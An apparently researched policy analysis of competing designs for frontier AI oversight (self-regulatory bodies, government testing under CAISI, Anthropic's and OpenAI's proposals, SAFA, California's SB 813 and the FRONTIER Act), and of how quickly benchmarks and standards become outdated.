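The order of the two stages affects what a regulator would know after its first year. Google's FARO would have audit reports on whether companies had kept their promises. If enough companies had cooperated, Hassabis's body would have test results, and it could discover which tests were bad before companies had to pass them to release a model. His approach seems more likely to lead to usable substantive rules, but Google's gives the regulator something to enforce until those rules exist.

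### Who should supervise the body

In July, Bloomberg reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a plan for an independent regulator, modeled on FINRA, that would report to the SEC. Thomas, who relays the report, adds that White House chief of staff Susie Wiles was reviewing the plan. The administration has not published a text showing who would write the tests, who would sit on the board, or whether a failed test would stop a release.

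Thomas notes that the SEC has more experience than any other agency of supervising SROs, but lacks the technical expertise and security clearances to evaluate models for cyber or biological threats. Its officials could probably judge whether a board was balanced or whether a company had followed a required process, but they would find it much harder to judge whether a limit on a model's knowledge of dangerous viruses was too lax. The SEC would therefore be a competent supervisor of a body with mostly procedural rules, but it might approve substantive rules with little scrutiny.

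Thomas would instead build the supervising agency around the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's unit for testing frontier models. He would separate CAISI's testing staff from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which writes standards but does not regulate, and give that staff power over the SRO. He rejects the Treasury because it lacks technical expertise, and the Energy Department partly because it would treat every question as an energy question.

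Models with published weights are hard for any agency to supervise because anybody can download and run them. Thomas proposes that the agency keep a publicly funded register of open-weight models that have passed its tests. An American company could deploy only models on the register, and would have to declare that it had not weakened a model's safeguards. Hassabis says his framework could apply to open and closed models from any country, but does not explain how a foreign developer with no American business would be made to submit one.

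### Giving the government the tests

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (June 2026) relies on CAISI rather than an industry SRO. It proposes that Congress make CAISI permanent, fund it properly, and let it hire experts quickly at competitive pay. Once CAISI had enough skilled staff, developers would have to submit their most capable models to it before public release. CAISI would examine what each model could do and whether its safeguards worked.

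CAISI could then recommend changes, but the developer would make the final decision on the release. The developer would publish the findings and say how it had responded. If CAISI missed a legal deadline, for example because of a staff shortage, the developer could release the model without penalty, so underfunding CAISI would weaken the whole scheme.

This arrangement separates technical standards from substantive rules more clearly than most. The government would write demanding tests and every leading developer would have to take them, but no result would legally count as a failure. A developer would break the rule by avoiding the test or hiding the findings. OpenAI is relying on publicity to create much of the pressure that a pass mark would otherwise create. This could work well for a company that needs the trust of hospitals and banks, but less well for one rushing to overtake its rivals.

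The blueprint adds yearly audits of whether a developer has followed its own framework, and periodic technical assessments by organisations that CAISI has certified. These assessments would cover powerful models the developer uses internally and the developer's progress towards AI that speeds up its own development. *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* explains OpenAI's support for Appia, a project that will write specifications for third parties to check. More of the technical content would then come from outside the developers, but they would still decide whether to release a model.

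In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed shared capability thresholds that are much stricter than the blueprint. They would be a substantive rule and would apply to development as well as release. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, endorsed the idea, according to Asianet Newsable's *After Blockbuster Anthropic IPO, OpenAI Wants AI Rivals To Agree*. Other developers would still have to agree to the thresholds, and somebody would have to check that they comply.

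A government tester would find it harder than an industry body to pay competitive salaries. Thomas concedes that Congress could give a government regulator industry funding, market salaries and faster procedures. But he points out that in practice it does not let civil servants earn $1 million a year, whereas it has repeatedly created SROs that can set their own pay. OpenAI suggests using the special hiring powers that Congress granted for the government's semiconductor programme. These would help, but they probably would not allow salaries to match those at a leading AI company.

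#### Anthropic's framework and its draft bill

Anthropic favoured giving the government more power than OpenAI did. In a June essay, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared frontier models to aeroplanes and argued that the government should block or reverse a release if a model did not "meet high standards of safety" (Turan, 2026, *US government should have authority to block dangerous AI models*). This would be a substantive rule, and a public official would judge whether a model met it.

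The company published its Advanced AI Framework the same day. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic wants tougher AI rules, new safety framework seeks stronger government oversight*, the framework applies to models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of Thomas's figure, but only if the developer's yearly AI revenue exceeds $500 million or its yearly AI research budget exceeds $1 billion. Thomas's rules would therefore cover a new company with a very large model but little revenue or research spending, while the framework would not.

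Under the framework proposed by Anthropic (2026), developers would test for four dangers: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up or worsen other risks. They would publish what they tested and found, and report major incidents within 15 days. Outside evaluators would review the work and could say publicly whether they agreed with the company's conclusions. Fines would depend on a company's worldwide revenue and rise with repeated violations. Anthropic says it is more confident about some parts of the framework than others, because frontier AI evaluation is still a young practice.

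In October the company circulated a draft bill in Congress that sets a much higher bar for blocking a model. According to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*, the government could act only against a foreseeable and imminent danger that met SB 53's threshold for a catastrophe (more than 50 deaths or severe injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage). The danger would have to come from a cyberattack, a biological weapon or a model escaping its developer's control. Even then, the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge to suspend the model, and no other agency could halt it independently.

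The bill is therefore quite different from aircraft certification, which Amodei used as a comparison. An aircraft that fails its tests doesn't fly, whether or not a crash is imminent. Under the bill, a model could do badly in a biological weapons test and stay on the market because officials could not prove that an attack was near. Anthropic has an understandable reason to want a judge involved. Washington forced it to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks in June, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic proposes federal AI safety law to Congress*. A court would protect developers from arbitrary decisions, but the high threshold would also make justified restrictions harder to impose.

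The evaluators would have to register with the Commerce Department and report any imminent danger within 72 hours. Developers could pay them directly, as long as the fee did not depend on the result. This condition would remove the most obvious conflict of interest, though an evaluator would still have a reason to please the developer paying it.

Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI, a think tank, called Anthropic's bill "pretty reasonable" and said it was more than other leading developers had done, but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a competing bill in the House of Representatives. *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), a summary by the law firm Baker Botts, stresses that the bill is an early, private draft, so its terms could easily change.

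OpenAI and Anthropic both want federal law to replace parts of the state laws that now bind them. In June Anthropic said Congress should do this only if the federal law was at least as strong as Anthropic's own framework, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*. The October bill would override state rules on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports, but it would make it harder to block a model than Amodei's essay suggested, so it is debatable whether the bill meets Anthropic's condition.

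### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are developing the plan that seems closest to becoming a real organisation, but it has the least public detail. OpenAI has said that the idea came from Hassabis's proposal, according to The Straits Times. Most of the other details come from anonymous sources, who told The Information that the organisation is tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA) and would have no government oversight. Stan (2026) repeats the main points in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* but notes that her outlet had not verified them.

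The three companies initially wanted federal supervision. The White House drafted an executive order for a public-private regulator, but it did not win enough support inside the administration. *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese report by 李, attributes the lack of support to public opposition from Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. The draft order may have been a version of Bessent's plan.

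The White House then told the three companies to find consensus in the industry before the government became involved, according to Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL, OpenAI, Anthropic Are Reportedly Building Their Own AI Safety Watchdog*. This condition gave the plan's opponents in the industry a say over whether federal supervision would happen at all. Meta and Nvidia did sign the White House Accord a few days after the SAFA story appeared, so they may object less to safety promises than to a regulator that could enforce them.

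SAFA's reported remit has four parts:

- supporting outside organisations that test models before release;
- setting guidelines for reporting safety and security incidents;
- defining how the developers' voluntary safety commitments should work in practice;
- setting qualifications for independent auditors.

The guidelines on incidents and the qualifications for auditors would be procedural. The work on testing could be technical or procedural, depending on whether SAFA set a pass mark or only described a good test. Defining the voluntary commitments could matter more than it seems. For example, many developers promise to test for biological risk before release but mean different things by it. If SAFA defined an adequate test, auditors could hold every member to the same promise, even if each company chose its own limit.

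The working group had not agreed whether SAFA should test models itself. Asianet Newsable reports that some members think CAISI lacks the resources to test frontier models thoroughly and want SAFA to run additional evaluations. SAFA would need far more money and computing power to run its own testing laboratory than to only write guidelines, but the published reports do not explain how the companies would fund SAFA.

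It was also unclear who would have to take part. SAFA would set the benchmarks that determine which models need evaluation, but it did not expect to include Meta or many open-source developers in the first round, according to 李. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, had already accused the leading American companies of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He agreed that AI needs guardrails but objected to who would write them. His complaint would be stronger against substantive rules, since a test that suits three companies' products could keep a fourth company's off the market.

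The working group had considered prominent people from both parties to lead SAFA. Its possible chief executives were Sriram Krishnan, who advised the Trump administration on AI, and Arati Prabhakar, who ran President Biden's science office. Former Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice was a possible chair. The group had not yet approached some of the candidates. The reports don't give the split between independent and industry directors.

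Stan notes that SAFA's enforcement powers are also unstated. Without a law behind it, SAFA could presumably expel a member or publish that member's failures, but could not fine a company that had never joined. In April, Thomas said the Frontier Model Forum lacked three things a real SRO would need: legal authority, compulsory membership and government oversight. As reported, SAFA would lack all three. One person who had worked with the Forum doubted that a new organisation would solve the problem, and told The Information that companies and policymakers sometimes create one in response to public worry.

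As a possible halfway stage, Thomas suggests that the president could use the Defense Production Act, a law on industrial cooperation for national security, to sponsor a voluntary agreement among developers and shield it from antitrust claims. A new body would write testing guidelines, CAISI would approve them, and the government would buy AI only from companies that complied. SAFA could fill this role if the White House changed its mind. Some of the companies' representatives still hoped for a relationship with the government. Claims that SAFA has already launched have so far come from a news aggregator, not the companies.

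### The designs side by side

None of these proposals gives a number for how capable a model may be before its developer must add safeguards or stop. They differ in whether anyone outside the company would eventually choose that number, and in what would happen to a company whose model exceeded it.

| Design | Who writes the technical content | Who tests | Who can block a release | Type of rule | Still unclear |
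|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thomas's SRO | The SRO's staff, with approval from its board and the agency | The SRO's examiners | The SRO and the agency | Substantive tests within a fixed procedure | The pass marks |
| Google's FARO | Developers at first, then the FARO | Independent auditors, in the second stage | Not stated | Procedural, then substantive | When the second stage begins; the balance of the board; penalties |
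| Hassabis's Standards Body | The body, in consultation with developers at first | The body, with federal agencies and national laboratories | Nobody at first; later a model must pass | Voluntary tests, then substantive rules | Who decides that the tests are ready; who enforces a failure |
| Bessent's plan | Not public | Not public | Not public | Too little detail to say | Almost everything except the FINRA model and the SEC's role |
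| OpenAI's blueprint | CAISI for evaluations; developers for their own frameworks | CAISI and the assessors it certifies | Only the developer | Procedural: compulsory tests without a pass mark | Which models need evaluation; the size of penalties |
| Anthropic's framework and draft bill | Mainly developers and outside evaluators | Developers, then outside evaluators | The government in June; a federal judge in the October draft | Procedural, with an emergency power to stop a model | What would prove that a danger is imminent |
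| SAFA | SAFA | Outside organisations, and perhaps SAFA | Not stated | Mostly procedural as reported, with room for substantive tests | Enforcement, funding, membership and the make-up of the board |

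## Could competing private verifiers write the technical rules instead?

Thomas, Google and Hassabis would each rely on a single body for technical standards. Other proposals would divide that work among several competing organisations. The government would decide what result it wants, private verifiers would work out how to test for it, and each developer would hire the verifier it prefers. Congress then wouldn't have to define what makes a model safe, and no single industry body would control the tests.

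### How a regulatory market would work

*Regulatory Markets* (2023), by the legal scholar Hadfield and Clark, who works at Anthropic, gives the fullest account of this idea. They argue that governments lack the skill to turn a goal such as safety into technical requirements, and that handing the job to industry standards bodies lets private engineers make political choices. They add that the standards bodies have not filled the technical gap either, citing ISO/IEC 42001 as an example.

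Under their scheme, the government first sets an outcome. This can be a number, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars, or a principle, such as public confidence in road safety. Companies and non-profits then apply for licences as private regulators, and must show that their methods achieve the outcome. Every AI company within the scheme must sign a contract with one of these regulators. The regulator can write rules, inspect, demand data and, if the government authorises it, collect fines. A company that finds its regulator too expensive can switch to another.

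The private regulators are supposed to compete on cost and efficiency but not on safety, because they all need to reach the same outcome to keep their licences. *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020), an early version of the scheme, already included that condition. Hadfield and Clark think governments are bad at building better testing tools, and hope the prospect of profit will attract investors and engineers to do it.

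The government's outcome-based rule applies to the private regulators, and each regulator chooses what kind of rule to impose on its clients. In banking, one regulator might prescribe a particular technique for protecting customers' data, while another might let banks propose their own techniques and test them. A regulatory market therefore leaves open the choice between substantive and procedural rules, but it makes it possible to compare the results of different choices if those results can be measured.

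Hadfield and Clark work through one example for frontier AI, the danger that a model helps someone make a biological weapon. The government would announce a date by which every frontier developer must hire a licensed red-teaming company. An expert group would grant the licences, at first on the general principle that a red-teaming company's testing must justify "high confidence" that skilled attackers could not use the model to improve their ability to make certain toxins. The experts would decide what counts as high confidence, reassess the companies often, and gradually add more detailed requirements or numerical measures.

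In this example, the government and the red-teaming companies divide the work less than they would in theory. The experts cannot compare the companies by counting biological attacks, so they have to judge the companies' tests instead. As they add detailed requirements, the government supplies more of the technical content.

### Private governance and the liability shield

The policy analyst Dean Ball proposed a voluntary scheme, usually called private governance. In Thomas's account, the government certifies several private governing bodies, and a developer that joins one avoids direct regulation and gets a liability shield, which protects it from certain lawsuits. If one member's safety lapse leads the government to decertify the body, all its members lose the shield.

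The collective penalty is meant to stop developers from choosing the laxest body. A careful developer would avoid a body that admitted reckless companies, because it could lose the shield through their mistakes. Thomas objects that the model also allows bodies with very few members, which removes most of that pressure. A developer in a body of two has only one other company watching it. Thomas would set a minimum membership, but he thinks the result would be an SRO without the government oversight and public rulemaking.

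There are only about a dozen frontier developers, so requiring each body to have at least four members would allow three bodies at most. The government might also hesitate to decertify one of them, because that would expose several innocent companies to lawsuits.

The liability shield is also a weaker reward than it seems. Thomas points out that developers already discount the cost of lawsuits after a catastrophe because they know they could never pay the full damages, so protection from those lawsuits is worth less to them. The shield would be most valuable against claims for smaller harms, which aren't the main reason for regulating frontier models.

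### What California enacted

California's SB 813 began as something close to private governance. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) collects the official summaries of each version of the bill. In the 2025 version, the state attorney general would have designated private "multistakeholder regulatory organizations" for three years at a time. They would have certified AI models and withdrawn certificates from models that fell short. If someone sued the developer of a certified model over an injury or property damage, the court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care, unless the plaintiff proved otherwise.

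Legislators removed most of this from SB 813. The January 2026 version would instead have created a state commission to designate "independent verification organizations", according to the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026). A later version allowed audits against an "advanced safety standard", according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. The law that Governor Newsom signed on 9 September 2026 has no new commission, advanced safety standard or presumption of reasonable care.

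The enacted text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives the state's Government Operations Agency until January 2028 to set the criteria for designating verifiers. Applicants to be verifiers must describe their qualifications and the benchmarks, metrics and methods they propose to use. Verifiers therefore still write technical content, but developers don't have to hire one. The audits the law defines assess the internal controls, processes or systems a company needs to comply with state law. For a frontier developer, that would presumably include checking that it follows its own framework, as SB 53 requires.

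In a lawsuit, an audit under one of the standards the agency identifies is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. A developer could show the audit to a jury as evidence of care, and the plaintiff could argue that the audit was poor. This is a much weaker reward than the original presumption. It may appeal to a developer that expects to pass, but a careless developer can decline to be audited.

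The agency must also create procedures for suspending a verifier. It has to consider false statements, conflicts of interest, missing records, poor cybersecurity, and failures to follow appropriate standards. The list doesn't include whether the models a verifier approved turned out to be safe. Badly misjudging a model's safety could count as conduct that calls the verifier's competence into question, but most of the grounds concern how the verifier did its work. Under SB 813, the agency would therefore supervise verifiers mainly through procedural rules, whereas Hadfield and Clark would judge them by results.

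Thomas criticised an earlier version in April because it gave AI companies no direct role in setting standards and left participation voluntary. The final law partly addresses the first complaint by requiring the agency's working groups to include engineers from competing AI companies, but participation is still voluntary. The law takes effect on 1 January, according to Senator McNerney's office. CIO Dive reported that Newsom also signed a companion bill that creates a state registry of AI auditors.

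### The FRONTIER Act

The federal bill is much closer to a real regulatory market, because the largest developers would have to take part. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) in July. It separates two questions that an auditor might otherwise confuse:

- **Did the developer follow its framework?** Developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years must hire an outside auditor every year to find out.
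- **Is the framework good enough?** Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years must also hire a licensed verifier to assess this, along with their monitoring and safeguards.

According to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), the June draft would have had the head of CAISI license verifiers to do both jobs. The July bill assigns the licensing to an under secretary of commerce for AI security.

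The required outcome is "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", which means that a model's expected benefits must outweigh its catastrophic risk. This standard is substantive but very vague. Two competent verifiers could run the same tests and disagree, because there is no accepted way to weigh faster medical research against a small chance of a pandemic. The under secretary would have to approve each verifier's benchmarks and methods, including its plan for keeping them up to date, and those approvals would determine much of what the standard means.

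Once hired, a verifier would report to the government and the developer at the same time, at least every six months. The developer would have 14 days to say what it would do about any recommendations. The verifier would then have seven days to say whether that response was enough. If new information undermined an earlier finding, the verifier would have seven days to send a supplementary report.

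Ignoring the verifier would not automatically keep a model off the market. A developer could be fined up to $1 million a day for refusing access or failing to respond. The bill sets no fine for rejecting the verifier's advice, though later regulations might make some corrections compulsory. The commerce secretary could suspend a model only if it posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and a verifier that found such a risk would have to alert the secretary within 72 hours. Even Fathom (2026), a non-profit that advocates independent verification and was the official source of SB 813, wants the government to have more power to make companies fix problems earlier.

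Supporters like the bill's flexibility. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, praises it for licensing verifiers instead of writing detailed technical standards into law. Fathom argues that competing verifiers can improve their methods as the science develops. But the bill was still far from becoming law in September, when LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) showed it pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee with three sponsors from each party. At that point, Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and said a combined AI bill could be ready for a floor vote in December, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026).

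### Why a developer might prefer a lenient verifier

A developer usually wants a quick, cheap assessment that doesn't delay its model. If two verifiers have the same licence, the developer has a reason to hire the one that finds fewer problems. The stricter verifier then loses clients unless the lenient one risks losing its licence.

Suppose, for illustration, that leniency earns a verifier an extra $20 million a year and its licence is worth $200 million. The verifier profits from leniency unless it faces more than a 10 percent chance each year of losing the licence as a result. If the government acts only after a catastrophe, and leniency causes one every fifty years on average, the yearly chance of losing the licence is about 2 percent. The expected loss is then $4 million a year, far less than the $20 million gain. For the threat of losing the licence to deter leniency, the government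 has to catch bad verification long before anyone gets hurt.

Hadfield and Clark accept that private regulators might help their clients cheat, and cite two cautionary examples from other industries. Credit rating agencies had no formal government oversight before the 2008 financial crisis, and the law protected them from liability for their mistakes. The Federal Aviation Administration relied heavily on Boeing to certify its own aircraft, but had too little money to supervise the work properly before the 737 MAX crashes.

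The FRONTIER Act deals with part of this problem. The under secretary would have to revoke a verifier's licence if models it had verified failed to reach the required level of safety, or if its methods became obsolete. A verifier could keep its licence by showing that it had reported the weakness, recommended an adequate correction, and been ignored. This would give it a reason to report problems its client would rather not hear about. It might also report too many, since a long list of warnings could protect it if something went wrong.

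But the bill also repeats a feature of the credit rating system. A licensed verifier would be immune from lawsuits over a catastrophe unless a victim proved wilful misconduct that led to death or serious injury. More organisations might become verifiers because of this immunity, but a careless verifier would risk little beyond losing its licence.

The small number of developers adds to the problem. Hadfield and Clark say that two or three companies would be too few to support a competitive market of regulators. Perhaps fewer than ten developers would count as very large under the bill. With five verifiers, each would have only one or two clients, and losing a client could put a verifier out of business. The government would also find it awkward to revoke a licence if the remaining verifiers were too busy to take over the work. It could limit market shares and make it easier for developers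 to switch verifiers, as Hadfield and Clark suggest, but neither measure would increase the number of clients.

*Both eyes open* (2023), which models regulatory markets as a game between regulators and AI companies, raises the further question of whether new verifiers could avoid being bought by the companies they regulate. Under the FRONTIER Act, a verifier bought this way should lose its licence because it would no longer be independent. The developer would not gain control of a licensed verifier, but the market would still lose a competitor.

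### Would the government have to repeat the tests?

In many industries, the government can judge a private regulator by measuring outcomes among its clients. If self-driving cars under one regulator crash more often than others, officials can find out within months by comparing crash rates. They can check a bank's regulator by sampling transactions for money laundering.

Catastrophes from frontier models should be far too rare for a government to judge verifiers by their safety records. Suppose a strict verifier oversees two developers for five years, and each developer has a 1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe in a year. The verifier has about a 90 percent chance of a clean record. A lax verifier that oversees two developers for the same period, each with a 5 percent chance per year, still has about a 60 percent chance. The government therefore learns very little from a clean record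 about which verifier to trust, even though the lax one allows five times as much risk.

The alternative is to measure something that can be observed more often, such as how well models resist attack in tests. Hadfield and Clark describe a Chinese standard for generative AI that works this way. A model must refuse at least 95 percent of the test questions it should refuse, and no more than 5 percent of those it should answer. Officials can easily check these percentages, but somebody has to write the questions and show that the scores predict real harm.

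Thomas bases his main objection on this problem. He argues that the government's experts would have to develop and run their own tests to know whether a verifier's results are valid, which would duplicate the verifier's work. He therefore prefers either an SRO that does the audits itself or the more procedural version of his design, with outside auditors. Officials can confirm fairly easily that an auditor spent thirty days with a model and had access to its weights, but it is much harder to confirm that the auditor would have found a serious danger.

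Proponents suggest several ways to keep verifiers from being lenient. Hadfield and Clark say that supervising five or ten private regulators is easier than supervising a thousand AI companies, and that competitors would have an incentive to expose one another's cheating. The government could also check only a sample of the verifiers' work. The FRONTIER Act would let the under secretary order a new assessment at any time to reproduce earlier findings, so a second verifier could repeat the first one's tests at the developer's or verifier's expense. The threat of a surprise check might discourage leniency even if checks were rare.

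The argument about numbers is weak for frontier AI, because there may be about as many verifiers as large developers. Sampling is a better answer because it greatly reduces the number of tests the government has to pay for. But it doesn't reduce the expertise the government needs, since someone must still decide which verifier is right when two disagree. Hadfield and Clark concede that governments would need more technical staff of their own. A second verifier may also share the first one's blind spots, or go easy on a rival that might later check its work.

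The government could reduce its dependence on rare events by testing the verifiers. For example, it could give each one a model with a hidden weakness and see which ones found it. A verifier that missed several could lose its licence without anyone having been harmed. This would require much less work than repeating every assessment, but officials would have to keep inventing realistic weaknesses as models improved. A verifier good at finding planted flaws might also still miss a new kind of flaw.

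The strength of the proponents' case depends on the danger. Failures in cybersecurity and control over AI agents have already caused smaller incidents, such as the Medicare breach. A government could investigate these and trace them to the verifier that approved the model. The FRONTIER Act would help by requiring developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. For biological weapons, there may be no small incidents to learn from, so the licensor would have to rely on tests and would need enough skill to judge them. Thomas is probably right that the savings largely disappear in that case. His procedural alternative would be easier to police, but officials would know less about whether the verifier's tests could detect the danger.

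## How fast do technical rules go out of date?

Several of the designs so far include a way to deal with outdated tests. Hassabis would update the Standards Body's evaluations perhaps every three months, and under the FRONTIER Act a verifier with obsolete methods would lose its licence. Legal scholars use the term "pacing problem" when a technology changes faster than people can write rules for it. How serious the problem is depends on how long a technical test stays useful and how long an organisation takes to write a standard.

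### How long a test stays useful

FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level mathematics problems, nearly all secret, that the research group Epoch AI uses to compare models. When it launched in July 2025 with 50 problems, the best model solved about 5 percent. GPT-5 Pro later solved 13 percent, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro solves math problems that stumped every AI model* reported that GPT-5.2 Pro raised the record from 19 to 31 percent. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 38 percent, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*.

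OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* claims that the next model in this series scored 98 percent, which on a set this small means all but one problem. On 12 September 2026, 量子位's *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026) reported that Astra had solved the last problem that no model had solved before, and that Epoch AI had declared the test saturated. Tier 4 had lasted 14 months before reaching this point, where it can no longer separate a very good model from a better one because both score near the top.

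The test also had faults for most of that time. In May 2026 an AI-assisted review flagged fatal errors in about a third of all FrontierMath problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*. In June Epoch AI corrected 12 of the original 50 Tier 4 problems and removed another 7, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, so scores from before and after that month are not strictly comparable.

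Such errors would matter more in a safety test. Suppose a rule bars the release of any model that completes more than 30 of 100 break-in tasks, but faults make 38 of the tasks impossible. A model that can do 45 percent of the other 62 would complete only about 28, so the developer could release it.

SWE-bench Verified, a test of programming skill, failed for different reasons. It asks a model to repair 500 faults in public software projects, then runs automatic checks on each repair. OpenAI published it in August 2024, after three engineers had reviewed every problem, and dropped it 18 months later. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains the company's decision. OpenAI's safety framework relies partly on tracking the ability this test was supposed to measure.

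One reason was that the answers had leaked, because the problems and their solutions are on the public internet, where developers gather training data. OpenAI tested one model each from Anthropic, Google and itself, and all three could recite details of some official solutions or problem descriptions. The other reason was faulty marking. Engineers audited 138 problems that an OpenAI model often failed and found serious flaws in 59.4 percent of them. One check required a function name that the problem never mentioned, so it rejected correct fixes.

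Those flaws affect about 82 problems, or 16 percent of the test. A model that had never seen the answers would therefore be very unlikely to score above 84 percent, and the record was already 80.9 percent. OpenAI competes on the test, so it is not a neutral judge, but Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* also labels the test "Flawed". Because leaked answers raise scores and faulty marking lowers them, a regulator could not tell from a steady score which error was larger.

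Tests can also run out of difficult tasks. METR, another research group, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026), METR warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, so it could not confidently distinguish a model with a 20-hour time horizon from one with a 60-hour time horizon.

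Three cases are too few to establish an average lifetime, and models may have improved faster at mathematics and programming than at other things. None of the three tests measures danger directly. But OpenAI also claims that Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity test, so tests more closely related to danger can apparently become too easy as well.

#### What a regulator can do with an old test

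A saturated test still has some uses. If a rule requires extra safeguards for any model that scores above 50 percent on hacking tasks, a score of 100 percent still triggers it. But the regulator gets no warning if the next model is more dangerous and needs stronger safeguards. A test with the safeguards switched on stays useful for longer, because a more capable model scores well only if its safeguards have improved too. The earlier example limit of two successful break-ins in a hundred could stay demanding for years if somebody kept replacing the tasks.

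Epoch AI has already found a harder mathematics test. Adamczewski and Bloom's *FrontierMath Erdős* collects 68 unsolved problems from a list named after the mathematician Paul Erdős. A model must prove or disprove each conjecture in a formal language that a computer can check, so there is no answer key to leak or get wrong. Astra solved 3 percent of the problems, and four other systems solved none.

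Astra was no weaker when its score fell from 98 to 3 percent, so a regulator could not reuse the old test's pass mark on the new one, and someone would have to choose another. Tests for biological weapons are also harder to replace. A computer can check a new proof, but no responsible laboratory would make a new pathogen to find out whether a model's design worked.

### How long a standard takes

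Roberts and Ziosi report in *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?* that ISO standards take 18, 24 or 36 months to develop. They interviewed 50 experts, including people who write standards, use them or work at rival organisations. Some complained that efforts to include more people had slowed consensus further, because newcomers reopened nearly settled questions. One estimated that a newcomer needs more than 18 months to feel comfortable taking part.

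ISO has faster routes, including one that lets an outside organisation submit its own specification for approval. Roberts and Ziosi think that these are still slow compared with AI development, and that their lighter scrutiny makes capture by companies more likely.

If a committee had begun a standard based on SWE-bench Verified in the month OpenAI published the test, then on ISO's shortest schedule it would have finished in February 2026, the same month OpenAI abandoned the test. A standard based on Tier 4, begun in July 2025, would appear in January 2027 at the earliest, four months after Epoch AI declared that test saturated.

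The European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC have had similar trouble. Their joint committee, JTC 21, is writing the technical standards that companies can follow to show that they comply with the AI Act. The committee missed the European Commission's original deadline of April 2025. Its work mainly concerns "high-risk" uses of AI, such as those in education and the courts, rather than frontier models. The EU has since postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, *Regulating AI Agents*, 2026). Even the earlier date is more than six and a half years after the Commission proposed the Act in April 2021.

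An industry body for frontier AI could move faster. It would have perhaps a dozen members instead of dozens of national delegations, and its staff could draft a test in weeks, although making the test binding might take much longer.

### What the doubling rate implies

METR's time horizons give a rough way to compare the two speeds. If the horizon doubles every *d* months, it grows by a factor of 2^(*t*/*d*) over *t* months. METR's long-run series, which starts in 2019, gives a doubling time of about seven months. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) puts the more recent figure at roughly four months.

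| Time to write the rule | Growth in task length, doubling every 4 months | Growth in task length, doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.7-fold | 1.3-fold |
| 1 year | 8-fold | 3.3-fold |
| 18 months | 23-fold | 6-fold |
| 2 years | 64-fold | 11-fold |
| 3 years | 512-fold | 35-fold |

A committee might start work when models can do one-hour tasks and finish three years later. At the faster rate, models could by then do 512-hour tasks, or about three months of full-time work. At the slower rate, they could do 35-hour tasks, or less than a week of full-time work. The committee would have to guess which task length to write rules for, and could be wrong by a factor of almost 15. Over three months, the two rates lead to nearly the same task length, so a body that revises its tests every quarter hardly needs a forecast.

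Models also keep improving after a rule comes into force. If a rule takes one year to write and stays in force for two, the length of task that models can manage would grow 512-fold by the rule's last day, at the faster rate. A standards body could leave a margin by including tasks longer than any current model can manage. If the tasks are *k* times too long for today's models and the manageable length doubles every *d* months, the margin lasts *d* × log₂(*k*) months. A fourfold margin lasts 8 months at the faster rate and 14 at the slower one, and doubling the length of the tasks again adds only 4 or 7 months.

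All this assumes that the trend continues, and task length is only a rough measure of risk. METR's tasks come largely from software work, and a model that can do two hours of the right laboratory planning may be more dangerous than one that can do ten hours of bookkeeping. A success rate of one half is also more useful for some crimes than for others. It is more than enough for a hacker who can attack a thousand companies and needs to get into only one, but it may not be enough for someone who has to complete twenty difficult steps in a row. The danger may also rise sharply when models learn a particular skill and then change little for several doublings, or it may fall because safeguards have improved.

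### What ages quickly and what ages slowly

Test questions and scores go out of date first. Compute thresholds, such as California's 10²⁶ operations, also go out of date, because they only work if a given amount of training compute keeps producing the same level of ability. Suppose better methods halve the amount needed each year. After three years, a developer could match a model that took 10²⁶ operations with about 1.3 × 10²⁵, far below California's threshold. As computing gets cheaper, the same threshold would start to cover models well behind the frontier.

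Basic security rules last longer. Restricting who can copy a model's weights is sensible whatever the model can do, though thieves may get better at stealing them. Incident reporting depends even less on the technology. A duty to tell the government within 72 hours that an agent has broken into a hospital's network doesn't need rewriting when agents become more skilful. The aim of a rule lasts longest. Nobody expects to revise the aim that models shouldn't help people make nerve agents, although the method of checking whether they do has to change.

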